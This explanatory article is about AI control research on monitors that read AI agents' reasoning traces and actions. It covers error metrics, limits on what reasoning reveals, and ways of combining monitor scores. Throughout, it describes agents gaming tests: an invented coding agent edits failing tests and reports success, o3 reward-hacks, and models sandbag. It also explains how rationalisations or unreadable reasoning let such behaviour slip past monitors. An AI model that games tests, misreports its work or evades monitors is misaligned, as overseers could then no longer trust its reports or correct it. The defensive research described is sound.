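# Monitoring AI agents through their reasoning and their actions together

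## What monitors read and how their accuracy is measured

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a command line or a file editor. Most current agents run on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they act or answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or the reasoning trace. An agent therefore leaves two records, its reasoning and its actions. A second AI model, the monitor, can read one or both and judge whether the agent misbehaved. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), a report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, states that AI companies, outside testing organisations and governments already run such monitors during training, evaluation and deployment.

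Monitors mostly look for sabotage and reward hacking. Sabotage is harmful work that an agent hides within its assigned task. Reward hacking means exploiting the scoring method to get a high score, e.g. by making tests pass without solving the problem.

### One run, two records

In an invented but ordinary case, a company asks a coding agent to repair a function that calculates delivery dates, and supplies twelve tests that the repaired function must pass. The agent changes four lines and runs the tests, and two fail. Two more edits do not improve the result. The agent then opens the test file, changes the expected date in the two failing tests and runs all the tests again. All twelve pass, and the agent says in its final answer to the user that the repair succeeded.

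All of this appears in the action transcript, which records the agent's tool calls, the tools' responses and the final answer. A reader can see the edit to the test file but still has to judge why the agent made it, because programmers do correct faulty tests and the expected dates might have been wrong. If the agent wrote in its chain of thought at that step that the leap-year handling was still broken and that changing the expected values was the quickest way to get a pass, the innocent explanation is very hard to maintain. But an agent can consider a shortcut and then drop it, so only the actions confirm that it made the edit.

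METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores by modifying the tests or scoring code, or by obtaining an existing answer that the task used to check their work. A follow-up post, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, covers ten attempts by OpenAI's o3 model to speed up a fine-tuning script. An automated judge marked all ten as reward hacking. OpenAI hides most of o3's reasoning, but fragments appeared in the visible messages, including "There's a hack" and "Real training is unnecessary for scoring". These fragments show that a few words can be enough to establish the purpose of an action. Ten runs of one task are too few to establish how often o3 cheats in general.

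### The three views

An action-only monitor sees every tool call, every tool response and the final answer, but none of the reasoning. A reasoning-only monitor, which papers call CoT-only, sees only the chain of thought. A full-transcript monitor sees both the reasoning and the actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card compares monitors under these three conditions and calls the full-transcript condition "all messages". Outside OpenAI, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) use the same three names in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, which tests small open models.

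Tool responses belong with the actions, even though the agent does not write them. In the delivery-date run, the message that two tests failed is the output of a command, and the later edit to the test file makes little sense without it.

In practice, the records of reasoning and actions overlap. When an agent writes "I changed the expected dates and now everything passes" in its reasoning, a monitor that reads only the reasoning can learn much of what the agent did. Conversely, METR found that older models without a separate reasoning trace, such as GPT-4o, often mentioned a hidden assignment in their ordinary output, which a monitor without access to reasoning could read. The reasoning available to monitors also differs between models. METR had full traces from GPT-5 but only summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some designs use a separate monitor for each record and combine their scores,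 so the two monitors together read the same material as a full-transcript monitor.

Much of this research belongs to AI control, which develops safeguards meant to work even if the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a typical setup, a weaker model that the developers trust monitors a stronger one that they do not. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents its work as a step towards this kind of control.

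In the same announcement, OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. A poor result may therefore come from a weak monitor or from an agent whose reasoning leaves out relevant information. Monitorability is a looser requirement than faithfulness, which asks whether the chain of thought reflects the model's actual computation. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that doesn't write down 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. Its reasoning is then not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the same fact loses no information. For the coding agent, monitorability depends on whether a monitor can tell from the record that the agent tampered with the tests.

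### How a test establishes what the agent did

To grade a monitor, researchers need runs whose true status they know independently of the monitor. This known status is called the ground truth. Ordinary use is a poor source of it because bad runs are rare and nobody has a list of the ones that every monitor missed. Researchers therefore build situations in which they know a run's status in advance or can determine it from the result.

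One way to measure a monitor's accuracy is to give the agent a hidden side task. In METR's prototype test, the agent receives a main task, such as a machine-learning exercise, and an instruction to do something else without alerting the monitor. The nine side tasks include installing a software package with a known severe vulnerability, solving a mathematical puzzle and copying a line of text into a file. The monitor receives the main task and the transcript but not the second instruction. For comparison, METR collects "innocent" runs, in which the agent has only the main task. Several of the side tasks are harmless, so the test directly measures whether a monitor notices unrelated work and finds it suspicious. METR treats such work as a proxy for sabotage.

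Agents do not always complete the side task they are instructed to do. GPT-5 failed its side task in 9% of runs, and OpenAI's o3-pro almost always refused to install the vulnerable package. METR therefore counts a run as uncaught only if the agent completed the side task and the monitor did not flag it.

To test whether a monitor detects reward hacking, researchers can give a coding agent an impossible task, such as passing tests whose time limit is far too short for any correct solution. If the tests nevertheless pass, the agent must have cheated, and researchers can label the run without interpreting the agent's reasoning. OpenAI classes this as an outcome-property evaluation, in which the monitor has to predict a property of the result that the test designers can measure reliably. If a capable agent finds a legitimate solution that the designers overlooked, the label will be wrong, and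 a monitor that correctly clears the run will be penalised.

OpenAI's suite of 13 evaluations includes two other kinds. Intervention evaluations change something in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can find evidence of the change in the reasoning. Process evaluations use problems with few valid solution paths, which human experts list beforehand, and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the agent took. Both can involve only benign behaviour, so their results are better evidence of how informative the reasoning is than of whether a monitor would catch sabotage.

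Errors in the ground truth distort the monitor's measured accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card describes a test in which a hint might influence a medical diagnosis. The monitor appeared to raise many more false alarms on GPT-5.4 Thinking than on an earlier model. When OpenAI staff read those runs, they found that the agent's reasoning clearly discussed using the hint and that the monitor had correctly flagged this. The grading counted these flags as false alarms because using the hint had not made the diagnosis more accurate. OpenAI attributed the monitor's apparent decline to the test's design.

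### Thresholds, error rates and false alarms

A monitor usually gives each run a suspicion score. In METR's test, this is a number between 0 and 1, nominally the probability that the run should be flagged. Researchers then choose a threshold and flag every run that scores above it. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent runs that it flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent runs that it does not flag.

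Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so it tends to raise both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. A monitor can therefore have a high true positive rate merely because it flags many runs. To account for this, METR sets the threshold so that each monitor flags 5% of benign runs, then compares how many bad runs the monitors catch. For one pairing of an agent with a GPT-5 monitor, the threshold was 0.12. A run that the monitor rated as 80% likely to be fine would have been flagged, which is a good reason to treat the scores as a ranking and not as literal probabilities.

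The choice of cut-off can greatly change how many transcripts a monitor flags. OpenAI runs a monitor on its own coding agents that grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI reports that, on the same 63 transcripts, which its staff had picked out as borderline cases of severity 3, this monitor flagged 69% with the cut-off at severity 3 and 98.2% with the cut-off at severity 2. The lower cut-off also makes the review queue longer, and OpenAI's human reviewers mainly look at severity 3 and above.

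The length of that queue depends heavily on how rare misbehaviour is. Suppose an organisation monitors 100,000 runs, of which 100 involve sabotage, with a monitor that has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 80 of those 100 runs and also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which makes 999 false alarms. Only about 7% of its 1,079 flags are correct. If half of the runs had involved sabotage, as might happen in a test set, almost 99% of the same monitor's flags would have been correct. At the 5% false positive rate that METR uses for comparing monitors, the original 100,000 runs would produce 4,995 false alarms.

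The base rate in this example, though low, may still make the monitor look better than it would in practice. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and received about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate would have produced at least 100,000 false alarms on the same traffic. These figures don't include any bad behaviour the monitor missed.

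### One number for two error rates

Comparing many agents and many monitors is easier with a single number. OpenAI uses g-mean², which is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags each run with a 50% chance catches half of the bad runs and clears half of the innocent ones, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Random flagging at any other rate scores lower. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent runs. A monitor that flags 99% of bad runs and clears 99% of innocent ones scores 0.98, and the monitor in the sabotage example scores 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79.

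The more familiar alternative is F1, which combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flags that are right. Precision moves with the base rate, as the sabotage example showed, and F1 moves with it. If π is the share of runs that are bad, then

F1 = 2π × TPR / [π(1 + TPR) + (1 − π)(1 − TNR)]

OpenAI's researchers prefer g-mean² because they want to compare models that differ in how often they misbehave. The blog post *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains why with five imaginary models that differ only in how often they hack. They are equally transparent, and the monitor reaches 99% on both rates for each.

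| Share of runs with hacking | F1 | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.98 |

(The post lists the last F1 value as 0.33, but its formula gives 0.66.) F1 would make the best-behaved model look the hardest to monitor, although the monitor catches its rare hacks just as reliably. F1 also gives a high score to a useless monitor when misbehaviour is common. If 90% of runs are bad, a monitor that flags every run has an F1 of 0.95.

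Because g-mean² leaves out the base rate, the monitor in the sabotage example scored a respectable 0.79 even though 93% of its flags were false alarms. The measure suits comparisons between models or between views, but anyone deciding whether to deploy a monitor also needs the two rates separately and some estimate of how often agents misbehave. Multiplying the rates also hides the balance between them. A monitor that catches 64% of bad runs with no false alarms scores 0.64, and so does one that catches 80% of bad runs and correctly clears 80% of good ones. The difference matters where a single missed sabotage could be very harmful, because the first monitor misses 36% of bad runs and the second misses 20%.

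A monitor's accuracy is also hard to measure when a sample has few positive cases, which will happen more often if models misbehave less in tests. With two bad runs in a sample, the measured true positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Guan and colleagues do not report a result for outcome-property and process evaluations with fewer than three positive cases, which is still a low minimum.

Other groups' scores cannot always be converted to g-mean². METR's catch rates can be converted roughly. At a fixed false positive rate of 5%, a monitor that catches 60% of bad runs has a g-mean² of 0.57. Wang and colleagues' score cannot be converted because it has no term for false alarms. It covers only runs in which the agent had a cue and answered successfully, and compares the share of those runs that the monitor attributes to the cue with the minimum share that the cue must have caused, capping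 the result at 1. A monitor that flagged every run would score 1 on this measure but 0 on g-mean².

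## When reasoning tells a monitor more than actions do

How much a monitor gains from reading an agent's reasoning depends on what the monitor could have worked out without it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) defines this gain and derives an upper limit for it.

Their model has four parts. X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought, O is the output (the agent's final answer or action) and Y is the property the monitor has to predict. The prompt influences the reasoning, and the two together influence the output. Y depends only on the prompt and the output. In the delivery-date run, X is the repair job with its twelve tests, Z is what the agent wrote to itself, O is its edits and final message, and Y is whether it tampered with the tests. The job and the edits together determine Y, whatever the agent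 wrote in its reasoning.

Anwar and colleagues then compare two ideal monitors. One reads only the prompt, and the other reads the prompt and the reasoning. Both know the agent's true probabilities, e.g. how often it tampers on this prompt, and both make the best possible guess. The gain, δ, is the accuracy that reading the reasoning adds. The baseline here is the prompt alone and not the action transcript, so δ is not the advantage of a full-transcript monitor over an action-only one. The result is

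0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y;Z|X))

I(Y;Z|X) is the conditional mutual information between the property and the reasoning. It measures how much, on average, reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the property for someone who already has the prompt. It is zero if tampering and honest runs produce the same mix of reasoning texts. The unit is the nat. A yes/no question with even odds has 0.69 nats of uncertainty, so reading the reasoning can remove at most that much.

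The gain cannot be negative because an ideal monitor can ignore text that doesn't help. The gain also has an upper limit. An ideal monitor's accuracy is the average probability it assigns to the most likely label. Reading the reasoning cannot raise that probability by more than the total change in the label probabilities, which Pinsker's inequality limits to the square root of twice the information.

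### A worked example

Suppose that 30% of an agent's runs on a task are hacks. A telltale phrase appears in the reasoning of 80% of the hacks and 5% of the other runs. In 1,000 runs, the counts are:

| | Phrase present | Phrase absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Other runs | 35 | 665 | 700 |

A monitor that sees only the prompt does best by always answering "no hack", which is right 70% of the time. A monitor that looks for the phrase is right in 240 + 665 = 905 of 1,000 runs, or 90.5%, so δ is 20.5 percentage points. Checking for the phrase reduces uncertainty about whether a run is a hack from 0.61 to 0.31 nats, a gain of about 0.30 nats of information. The upper limit is then √0.60, or about 0.77.

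That limit is very loose, allowing a gain of 77 points when the prompt-only monitor had only 30 left to gain. It can be tightened because the most likely label's probability can rise by at most half of the total change that the proof uses. This halves the limit to 39 points, still almost twice the true gain. The limit is therefore more useful for ruling out gains than for predicting their size, since it shows that no monitor can gain anything from the reasoning when the information is zero.

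A companion result gives the minimum information needed to reach a target accuracy. For a yes/no property with even odds, Anwar and colleagues calculate that 70% accuracy needs at least 0.119 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats), 90% needs 0.531 and 99% needs 0.919. Moving from moderate to high reliability therefore takes much more information, and a reasoning trace that only hints at a hack will not provide enough.

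Accuracy can also hide a useful signal when misbehaviour is rare. If only 5% of runs are hacks and the phrase is as common in each group as before, 1,000 runs contain 40 hacks with the phrase and about 48 innocent runs with it. A run with the phrase is a hack only 46% of the time, so the best guess is still "no hack", accuracy stays at 95%, and δ is zero. Yet a monitor that flags the phrase still catches 80% of the hacks at a false positive rate of 5%. δ therefore understates the value of the reasoning for anyone who can tolerate some false alarms.

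### Informative about the output, silent on the property

Reasoning can reveal a lot about what an agent will do and still not help a monitor. Anwar and colleagues split the information that the reasoning carries about the output into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The term I(Y;Z|X) measures information about the monitored property, and I(O;Z|Y,X) measures information about the rest of the output. Neither term can be negative, so a gain requires a positive sum. A positive sum doesn't guarantee a gain, though, because all of the information may be about the rest of the output. If the coding agent reasons at length about whether to use a loop or a lookup table, a reader can predict much of the code. But if the agent is just as likely to tamper with the tests either way, the reader has learned nothing about tampering.

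Ordinary training gives no reason to expect the two kinds of information to appear together. In a follow-up paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out that training shapes the chain of thought to help produce a high-scoring output, whereas a monitor uses the text for a different purpose, so distinctions that matter only to the monitor may be missing from it. Both papers therefore reward models for reasoning that is informative about the output.

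### Why a perfect reader of actions would not need the reasoning

In this model, the prompt and the output determine everything predictable about Y. We can infer from the graph that an ideal monitor with the prompt and full output would predict Y no better by also reading the reasoning. The same inference applies to agents that alternate between reasoning and tool calls, if the whole action transcript counts as the output and Y depends only on the prompt and that output.

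Anwar and colleagues prove a related result, that an ideal reasoning monitor can do no better than an ideal output monitor. The output monitor can do much better when the same reasoning could lead to several outputs, only some of which have the property being monitored. In their example, a chain of thought describes a correct recursive algorithm, but whether the code runs out of stack memory and crashes depends on an implementation choice that the agent makes only when it writes the code. Broad features of a plan are easier to predict from reasoning than low-level details like this.

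An agent's reasoning can add information to a record of its actions in two situations: when the monitor reads the actions imperfectly, or when the actions do not determine the property the monitor is checking for.

Real monitors normally read imperfectly. Mutual information counts everything that a reader with unlimited computing power could extract, but a real monitor can use only what it can find. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but a reader who has only the product may never recover them, while a reader who also has a working note that lists them can look them up. Similarly, one changed comparison sign in a 3,000-line edit may fully establish that the agent disabled a security check, and a sentence in the reasoning can direct the monitor to it. Anwar and colleagues call information that a given class of predictors can exploit "usable information". Computation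 can create usable information, even though it cannot create information in the ordinary sense. They use this to explain why practical reasoning monitors outperformed practical output monitors in earlier experiments.

This advantage depends on the monitor. A more capable action monitor would find the comparison sign without the reasoning, so reading the reasoning would help less. When the output determines the property being checked, any measured benefit of reading the reasoning is specific to the monitor that researchers used.

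A monitor may need an agent's reasoning to judge properties such as intent. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous capabilities. The wrong answers are harmless in themselves and may be identical to those of a model that lacks the knowledge, so the monitor has to determine why the model gave them. The edited dates in the delivery-date run pose the same problem. If an honest agent and a dishonest one leave the same record of actions, a monitor can't tell them apart from that record, however well it reads it, but their reasoning might reveal the difference.

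The graph is wrong for such properties, because Y no longer depends only on X and O. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether their model applies when the monitor is looking for a property of the model's computation or of the model itself, such as awareness that it is being tested. If Y depends on more than X and O, even an ideal monitor of actions could do better by also reading the reasoning. But when intent leaves no trace in the actions, evaluators may have to label runs from the reasoning, and then they have no independent ground truth for testing a monitor that reads the same text.

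### Two ways in which a real monitor falls short

An ideal reasoning monitor in effect does two things. It predicts from the prompt and reasoning what the agent will output, and it judges whether that output has the property. Anwar and colleagues assign a separate error to each step. Write π for the agent's true output probabilities and q for the monitor's predictions of them. Write g for the correct judgement of an output and v for the monitor's judgement. The monitor's total error ε then satisfies

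ε ≤ E[KL(π ‖ q)] + E[KL(g ‖ v)]

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another and E is the average over runs. The first term is the information gap, and the second is the elicitation error. The monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2ε).

An information gap arises when a monitor cannot tell from the reasoning what the agent will do. Suppose the coding agent writes "use the fixture route again", and in this codebase the fixture route means replacing the expected values. A monitor that has never seen the codebase cannot connect the phrase to the edit, though it would immediately recognise the edit as tampering. Anwar and colleagues suggest choosing a monitor that better predicts the agent's behaviour, or adapting the monitor to samples of the agent's prompts, reasoning and outputs. If the monitor is a copy of the agent, the information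 gap is zero by construction.

Experiments on models that reason largely in numerical states instead of words may offer an example. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes tests in which monitors had to detect whether such a model had relied on a hint. Translating the states into text and training monitors on the translations closed the detection gap for mathematics but not for question answering. The mathematics result is consistent with an information gap, since the monitors improved once they had learned to read the translations. For question answering, the result alone doesn't show whether the translations lacked the evidence or the monitors could not judge it.

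Elicitation error remains even if the monitor predicts the output perfectly. The monitor may be too weak to judge the output, or its instructions may poorly define the property it is looking for. Anwar and colleagues encountered this problem when they moved a monitor prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a calibration set of 1,000 answers to mathematics problems, half of them hacks, the Llama monitor flagged 53.1% of the innocent answers, often treating ordinary mathematical reasoning as suspicious. They then rewrote the prompt to list standard techniques as legitimate and to require clear evidence of a hack. With the same model and answers, the false positive rate fell to 13.4%, though the stricter prompt may also have missed more hacks.

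A monitor misled by a rationalisation is also making an elicitation error. If the coding agent writes "these expected dates look outdated, so I will bring them into line with the function", the monitor can predict the edit exactly, but it still fails if it accepts the justification and classes the edit as maintenance. Anwar and colleagues put earlier reports of monitors distracted by such rationalisations in this category. They expect elicitation error to be the main problem with current models, which have limited ability to reason in a code that outsiders cannot read. But even an ideal monitor would fail when the property being monitored is intent and dishonest agents write exactly what honest ones would, because the text then contains no evidence to elicit.

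Evidence from a wider set of monitors also suggests that judgement is a serious weakness. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 3,010 labelled solutions and trajectories, with a benign counterpart for each case of misbehaviour. Monitors that missed less misbehaviour generally raised more false alarms, and the open-source models missed significantly more than the proprietary ones. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small open model on versions of a corpus of 153,581 examples, but it improved mainly on misbehaviour that resembled its training data. The benchmark does not separate failures of judgement from other misses, but in many of its cases the offending output is in plain view, so missing it is a failure of judgement.

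### Does necessary reasoning stay readable?

A common argument for trusting reasoning monitors is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues made this case in 2025 in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. As Bürger and colleagues summarise it, earlier monitoring failures occurred on tasks the model could have done without a chain of thought, so the text could have been a justification for an answer the model had already computed internally. When the model needs the text to reach its answer, the text should reveal how the model got there.

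Even supporters of this argument attach conditions to it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, require a chain of thought to be legible, meaning that a person can follow it, and to cover all the reasoning the model needed. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists two ways a monitor could still miss necessary reasoning: the model might not put the reasoning into words, or might encode it.

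The result of Anwar and colleagues shows a further weakness in relying on necessity, even when the reasoning is perfectly legible. If an agent needs its reasoning to produce an output, the reasoning generally carries information about that output. A monitor needs this information to gain anything from the reasoning, but it may not be enough, because it may all concern the legitimate part of the task. If the agent always produces the same output on a given prompt, an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt can already predict that output, so the reasoning adds no information in their sense, even though the agent needs it.

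Reasoning can also be informative when the model doesn't need it to do the task. On the simple Python problems that Anwar and colleagues used, a chain of thought raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate on a single attempt only from 68.4% to 69.4%. They trained one version of the model with a reward that hard-coded test answers could satisfy, and it hacked in 96% of runs. Another version, trained with a reward that also used a hidden test, hacked in 7%. The same reasoning-only monitor was right about 92% of the time on both versions, and neither reward used its verdicts. A monitor that flagged everything would have been right 96% of the time on the first version and 7% on the second, so the reasoning-only monitor's flags evidently depended on whether the model had hacked.

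A reasoning trace can also help a model answer correctly without accurately explaining the answer to a reader. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of these traces had correct syntax and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, which a casual reader could easily miss. In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the words in a tenth of the sentences in the training traces. Accuracy hardly changed, although none of the resulting traces passed the check. The models had only 124 million parameters, and an invalid trace does not prove that the model's internal computation was unsound. Still, the experiments give reason not to assume that a trace explains an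 answer just because it helps the model.

Bürger and colleagues tested the necessity argument directly. They replace the division into necessary and unnecessary reasoning with four levels, and illustrate them with a coding agent:

| Level | What requires the reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | An easy task and a simple hack, such as hard-coding test results |
| 1 | The answer | A hard task that the agent must reason about before it resorts to a simple hack |
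| 2 | The monitored property | Thoughts of hacking influence the reasoning, but no step deals specifically with them |
| 3.m | At least m consecutive steps devoted to the property | A complicated hack that the agent has to plan |

In the main experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B had to identify which of ten thyroid conditions a patient had. The researchers deleted one fact about the patient at a time and measured how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis. For example, if the rate falls from 50% to 40%, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an attribute labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. In its reasoning, the model almost never presented either as a factor.

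The patient's sex might still have affected the answer separately at the end, with the reasoning needed only for other parts of the diagnosis. To test this, the researchers took reasoning the model had written without the fact and inserted the fact into the prompt at the point where the answer had settled. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine attribute. Most of the influence had therefore passed through the reasoning, which puts these failures at level 2 or higher.

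These findings refute the claim that necessary reasoning is always monitorable, but they don't show that monitors would miss a plan for sabotage. The tasks were benign, the largest model had 31 billion parameters, and a patient's sex can change a diagnosis without the model having to reason about it. Bürger and colleagues think it very likely that Emmons's experiments, in which monitors performed almost perfectly, were at level 3.m. They hypothesize that reasoning at this level becomes monitorable if m is large enough, provided that training has not put direct pressure on the reasoning and the model can neither control its text well nor reason illegibly. On that view, a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning has a good chance of catching an elaborate plan to disable a security system. There is much less reason to expect it to catch a decision to change two dates in a test file, because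 that takes almost no planning, so the action transcript is the safer record in such cases.

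## How evidence from reasoning and actions is combined

An organisation that wants to catch both small hacks and elaborate plans has to use the reasoning and action records together. It can give the full transcript to one monitor, or run an action-only monitor and a reasoning-only monitor and combine their suspicion scores. It can then average the two scores, flag a run if either score is high, or flag it only if both are.

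### What each design does to misses and false alarms

A full-transcript monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions together, using one call per run with a long input. The reasoning can prevent a miss by showing that a doubtful edit was a hack, or prevent a false alarm by showing that an odd-looking edit was legitimate. It can also mislead the monitor into either error. The monitor's error rates depend on how well the model weighs the combined text, so they can't be calculated from the error rates of monitors that read only the reasoning or only the actions.

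The weighted average takes two calls per run. If A is the action score and R the reasoning score, the merged score is

S = w × A + (1 − w) × R

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Two fairly high scores can push S over its threshold even if neither monitor would have flagged the run alone, so averaging recovers some runs that both monitors would miss. But a low score from one monitor can also cancel a very high score from the other. The false positive rate depends on where the developers set the threshold for S.

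The other two designs merge verdicts instead of scores. Doctors have long used both to combine medical tests, and Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give their error rates. If the two monitors err independently, the rates are:

| Rule | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either score is high | TPR₁ + (1 − TPR₁) × TPR₂ | TNR₁ × TNR₂ |
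| Flag only if both are high | TPR₁ × TPR₂ | TNR₁ + (1 − TNR₁) × TNR₂ |

The either rule misses a bad run only if both monitors miss it, but it raises every false alarm that either monitor raises. The both rule misses more bad runs and raises fewer false alarms. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 runs are sabotage. If each monitor independently catches 80% of bad runs and flags 1% of innocent ones, the either rule catches 96 of the 100 and raises about 1,990 false alarms. The both rule catches only 64 but raises about 10 false alarms, so roughly 86% of its flags are correct, compared with 7% for one monitor alone.

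There are 16 possible rules for combining two yes/no verdicts. Böttcher and colleagues note that if both tests do better than chance, the only efficient choices are to accept a positive result from either test, to require a positive result from both, or to use one test alone. Any other rule can be replaced by one that lowers one error rate without raising the other.

The both rule also requires fewer monitor calls, because the second monitor reads only the runs that the first one flagged. In the example, the first monitor reads all 100,000 runs and the second reads 1,079, for a total of 101,079 calls. Under the either rule, the second monitor has to read the 98,921 runs that the first one cleared, for a total of 198,921 calls, almost as many as running both monitors on every run. Running the monitors one after the other does not change the error rates. Since the order affects only the total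 cost, it makes sense to consider the price of each test, which *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* treats as a key factor in such designs.

Another option that takes little compute is to use the second test only when the first is indeterminate, which *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls "believe the extreme". A developer could have an action-only monitor decide the clear cases and send cases with middling scores to a reasoning-only monitor, but hacks that look harmless in the actions would then never reach the reasoning-only monitor.

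### The ideal rule

All of these rules discard information, either by reducing a score to a verdict or by fixing the weights in advance. The best possible rule uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed evidence is in bad runs and in innocent ones:

LR = P(evidence | bad run) / P(evidence | innocent run)

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, flagging every run whose likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold catches at least as many bad runs as any other rule with the same false positive rate.

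Suppose, with invented numbers, that coding agents edit the test file in 60% of hacks and 3% of innocent runs. The edit then has a likelihood ratio of 20. Suppose also that the telltale phrase from the earlier example, found in 80% of hacks and 5% of innocent runs, is about changing the expected values. Its ratio is 16. If the two signs are independent once we know whether the run is a hack, the ratios multiply:

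LR(actions, reasoning) = LR(actions) × LR(reasoning) = 20 × 16 = 320

If one run in 1,000 is a hack, the odds of a hack are 1 to 999 before the evidence and 320 to 999 after it, or a probability of about 24%.

The independence assumption is doubtful here. An honest programmer who corrects a faulty test will often write about changing the expected values, so the phrase might appear in 40% of the innocent runs that include such an edit. If it still appears in 80% of the hacks that include one, it has a likelihood ratio of only 2 once the monitor knows about the edit. The combined ratio is then 40 and the probability about 4%. Multiplying the original ratios would have overstated the combined ratio eightfold. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* points out that researchers who know the true labels can test this kind of independence before relying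 on it.

Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so a weighted sum of scores can be an ideal rule if the scores are on the right scale. Raw suspicion scores usually aren't. If an action monitor rarely goes above 0.2 and a reasoning monitor uses the whole range from 0 to 1, an equal average will mostly follow the reasoning monitor. Biometrics researchers have the same problem when they combine scores from different sensors or matching algorithms. *Quality-Based Conditional Processing in Multi-Biometrics* (2022) describes converting each score to a log-likelihood ratio, a step called calibration, and adding the results. A more accurate matcher then has more influence on the total. Developers who know the base rate and how serious each type of error is can also calculate the best threshold, without searching for a new one whenever they replace a component.

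Adding separately calibrated scores still counts shared evidence twice, but fitting the weights jointly can correct for this. *Cross-Sensor Periocular Biometrics in a Global Pandemic* (2019), which compares methods of recognising people from the area around the eye, learns the weights by logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum that best predicts the label. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* uses the same technique to combine a radiologist's confidence scores from MRI and CT scans for lung cancer. Applying it to monitors is difficult because it needs labelled bad runs with both scores, and these come mostly from staged tests, whose sabotage may look different from real sabotage.

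### A worked example with two scores

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that the action score and the reasoning score are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Both average 0 on innocent runs, while on sabotaged runs the action score averages 1.5 and the reasoning score averages 2.0. Among runs with the same label, the two scores vary independently. The developers accept a false positive rate of 1%.

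A single score has to exceed 2.33 to keep to that rate. The action score exceeds 2.33 in 20% of sabotage runs, and the reasoning score in 37%.

For normal scores like these, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

1.5 × A + 2.0 × R − 3.125

so each score's best weight is proportional to how much sabotage raises it. The weighted part, 1.5A + 2.0R, averages 0 on innocent runs and 6.25 on sabotage runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The averages are therefore 2.5 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.0 for the reasoning score alone. With the threshold at 5.82, the merged score catches 57% of sabotage.

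Combining the scores can flag a run that neither score would flag alone. For example, a run with an action score of 2.0 and a reasoning score of 1.8 falls short of the 2.33 threshold on both, but its weighted sum is 6.6, well over the threshold for the sum. The actions are 6.5 times as likely under sabotage as in innocent work, and the reasoning is 5 times as likely, so together they are 32 times as likely.

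We can compare the designs by setting their thresholds so that each flags 1% of innocent runs in total:

| Design | Sabotage caught |
|---|---|
| Action score alone | 20% |
| Reasoning score alone | 37% |
| Flag if either is high | 38% |
| Flag only if both are high | 45% |
| Equal average | 56% |
| Best weights | 57% |

The "either" and "both" rules use equally strict thresholds for the two scores. Tuning the thresholds separately adds two or three points. The full-transcript monitor is missing because its result depends on how it reads the text.

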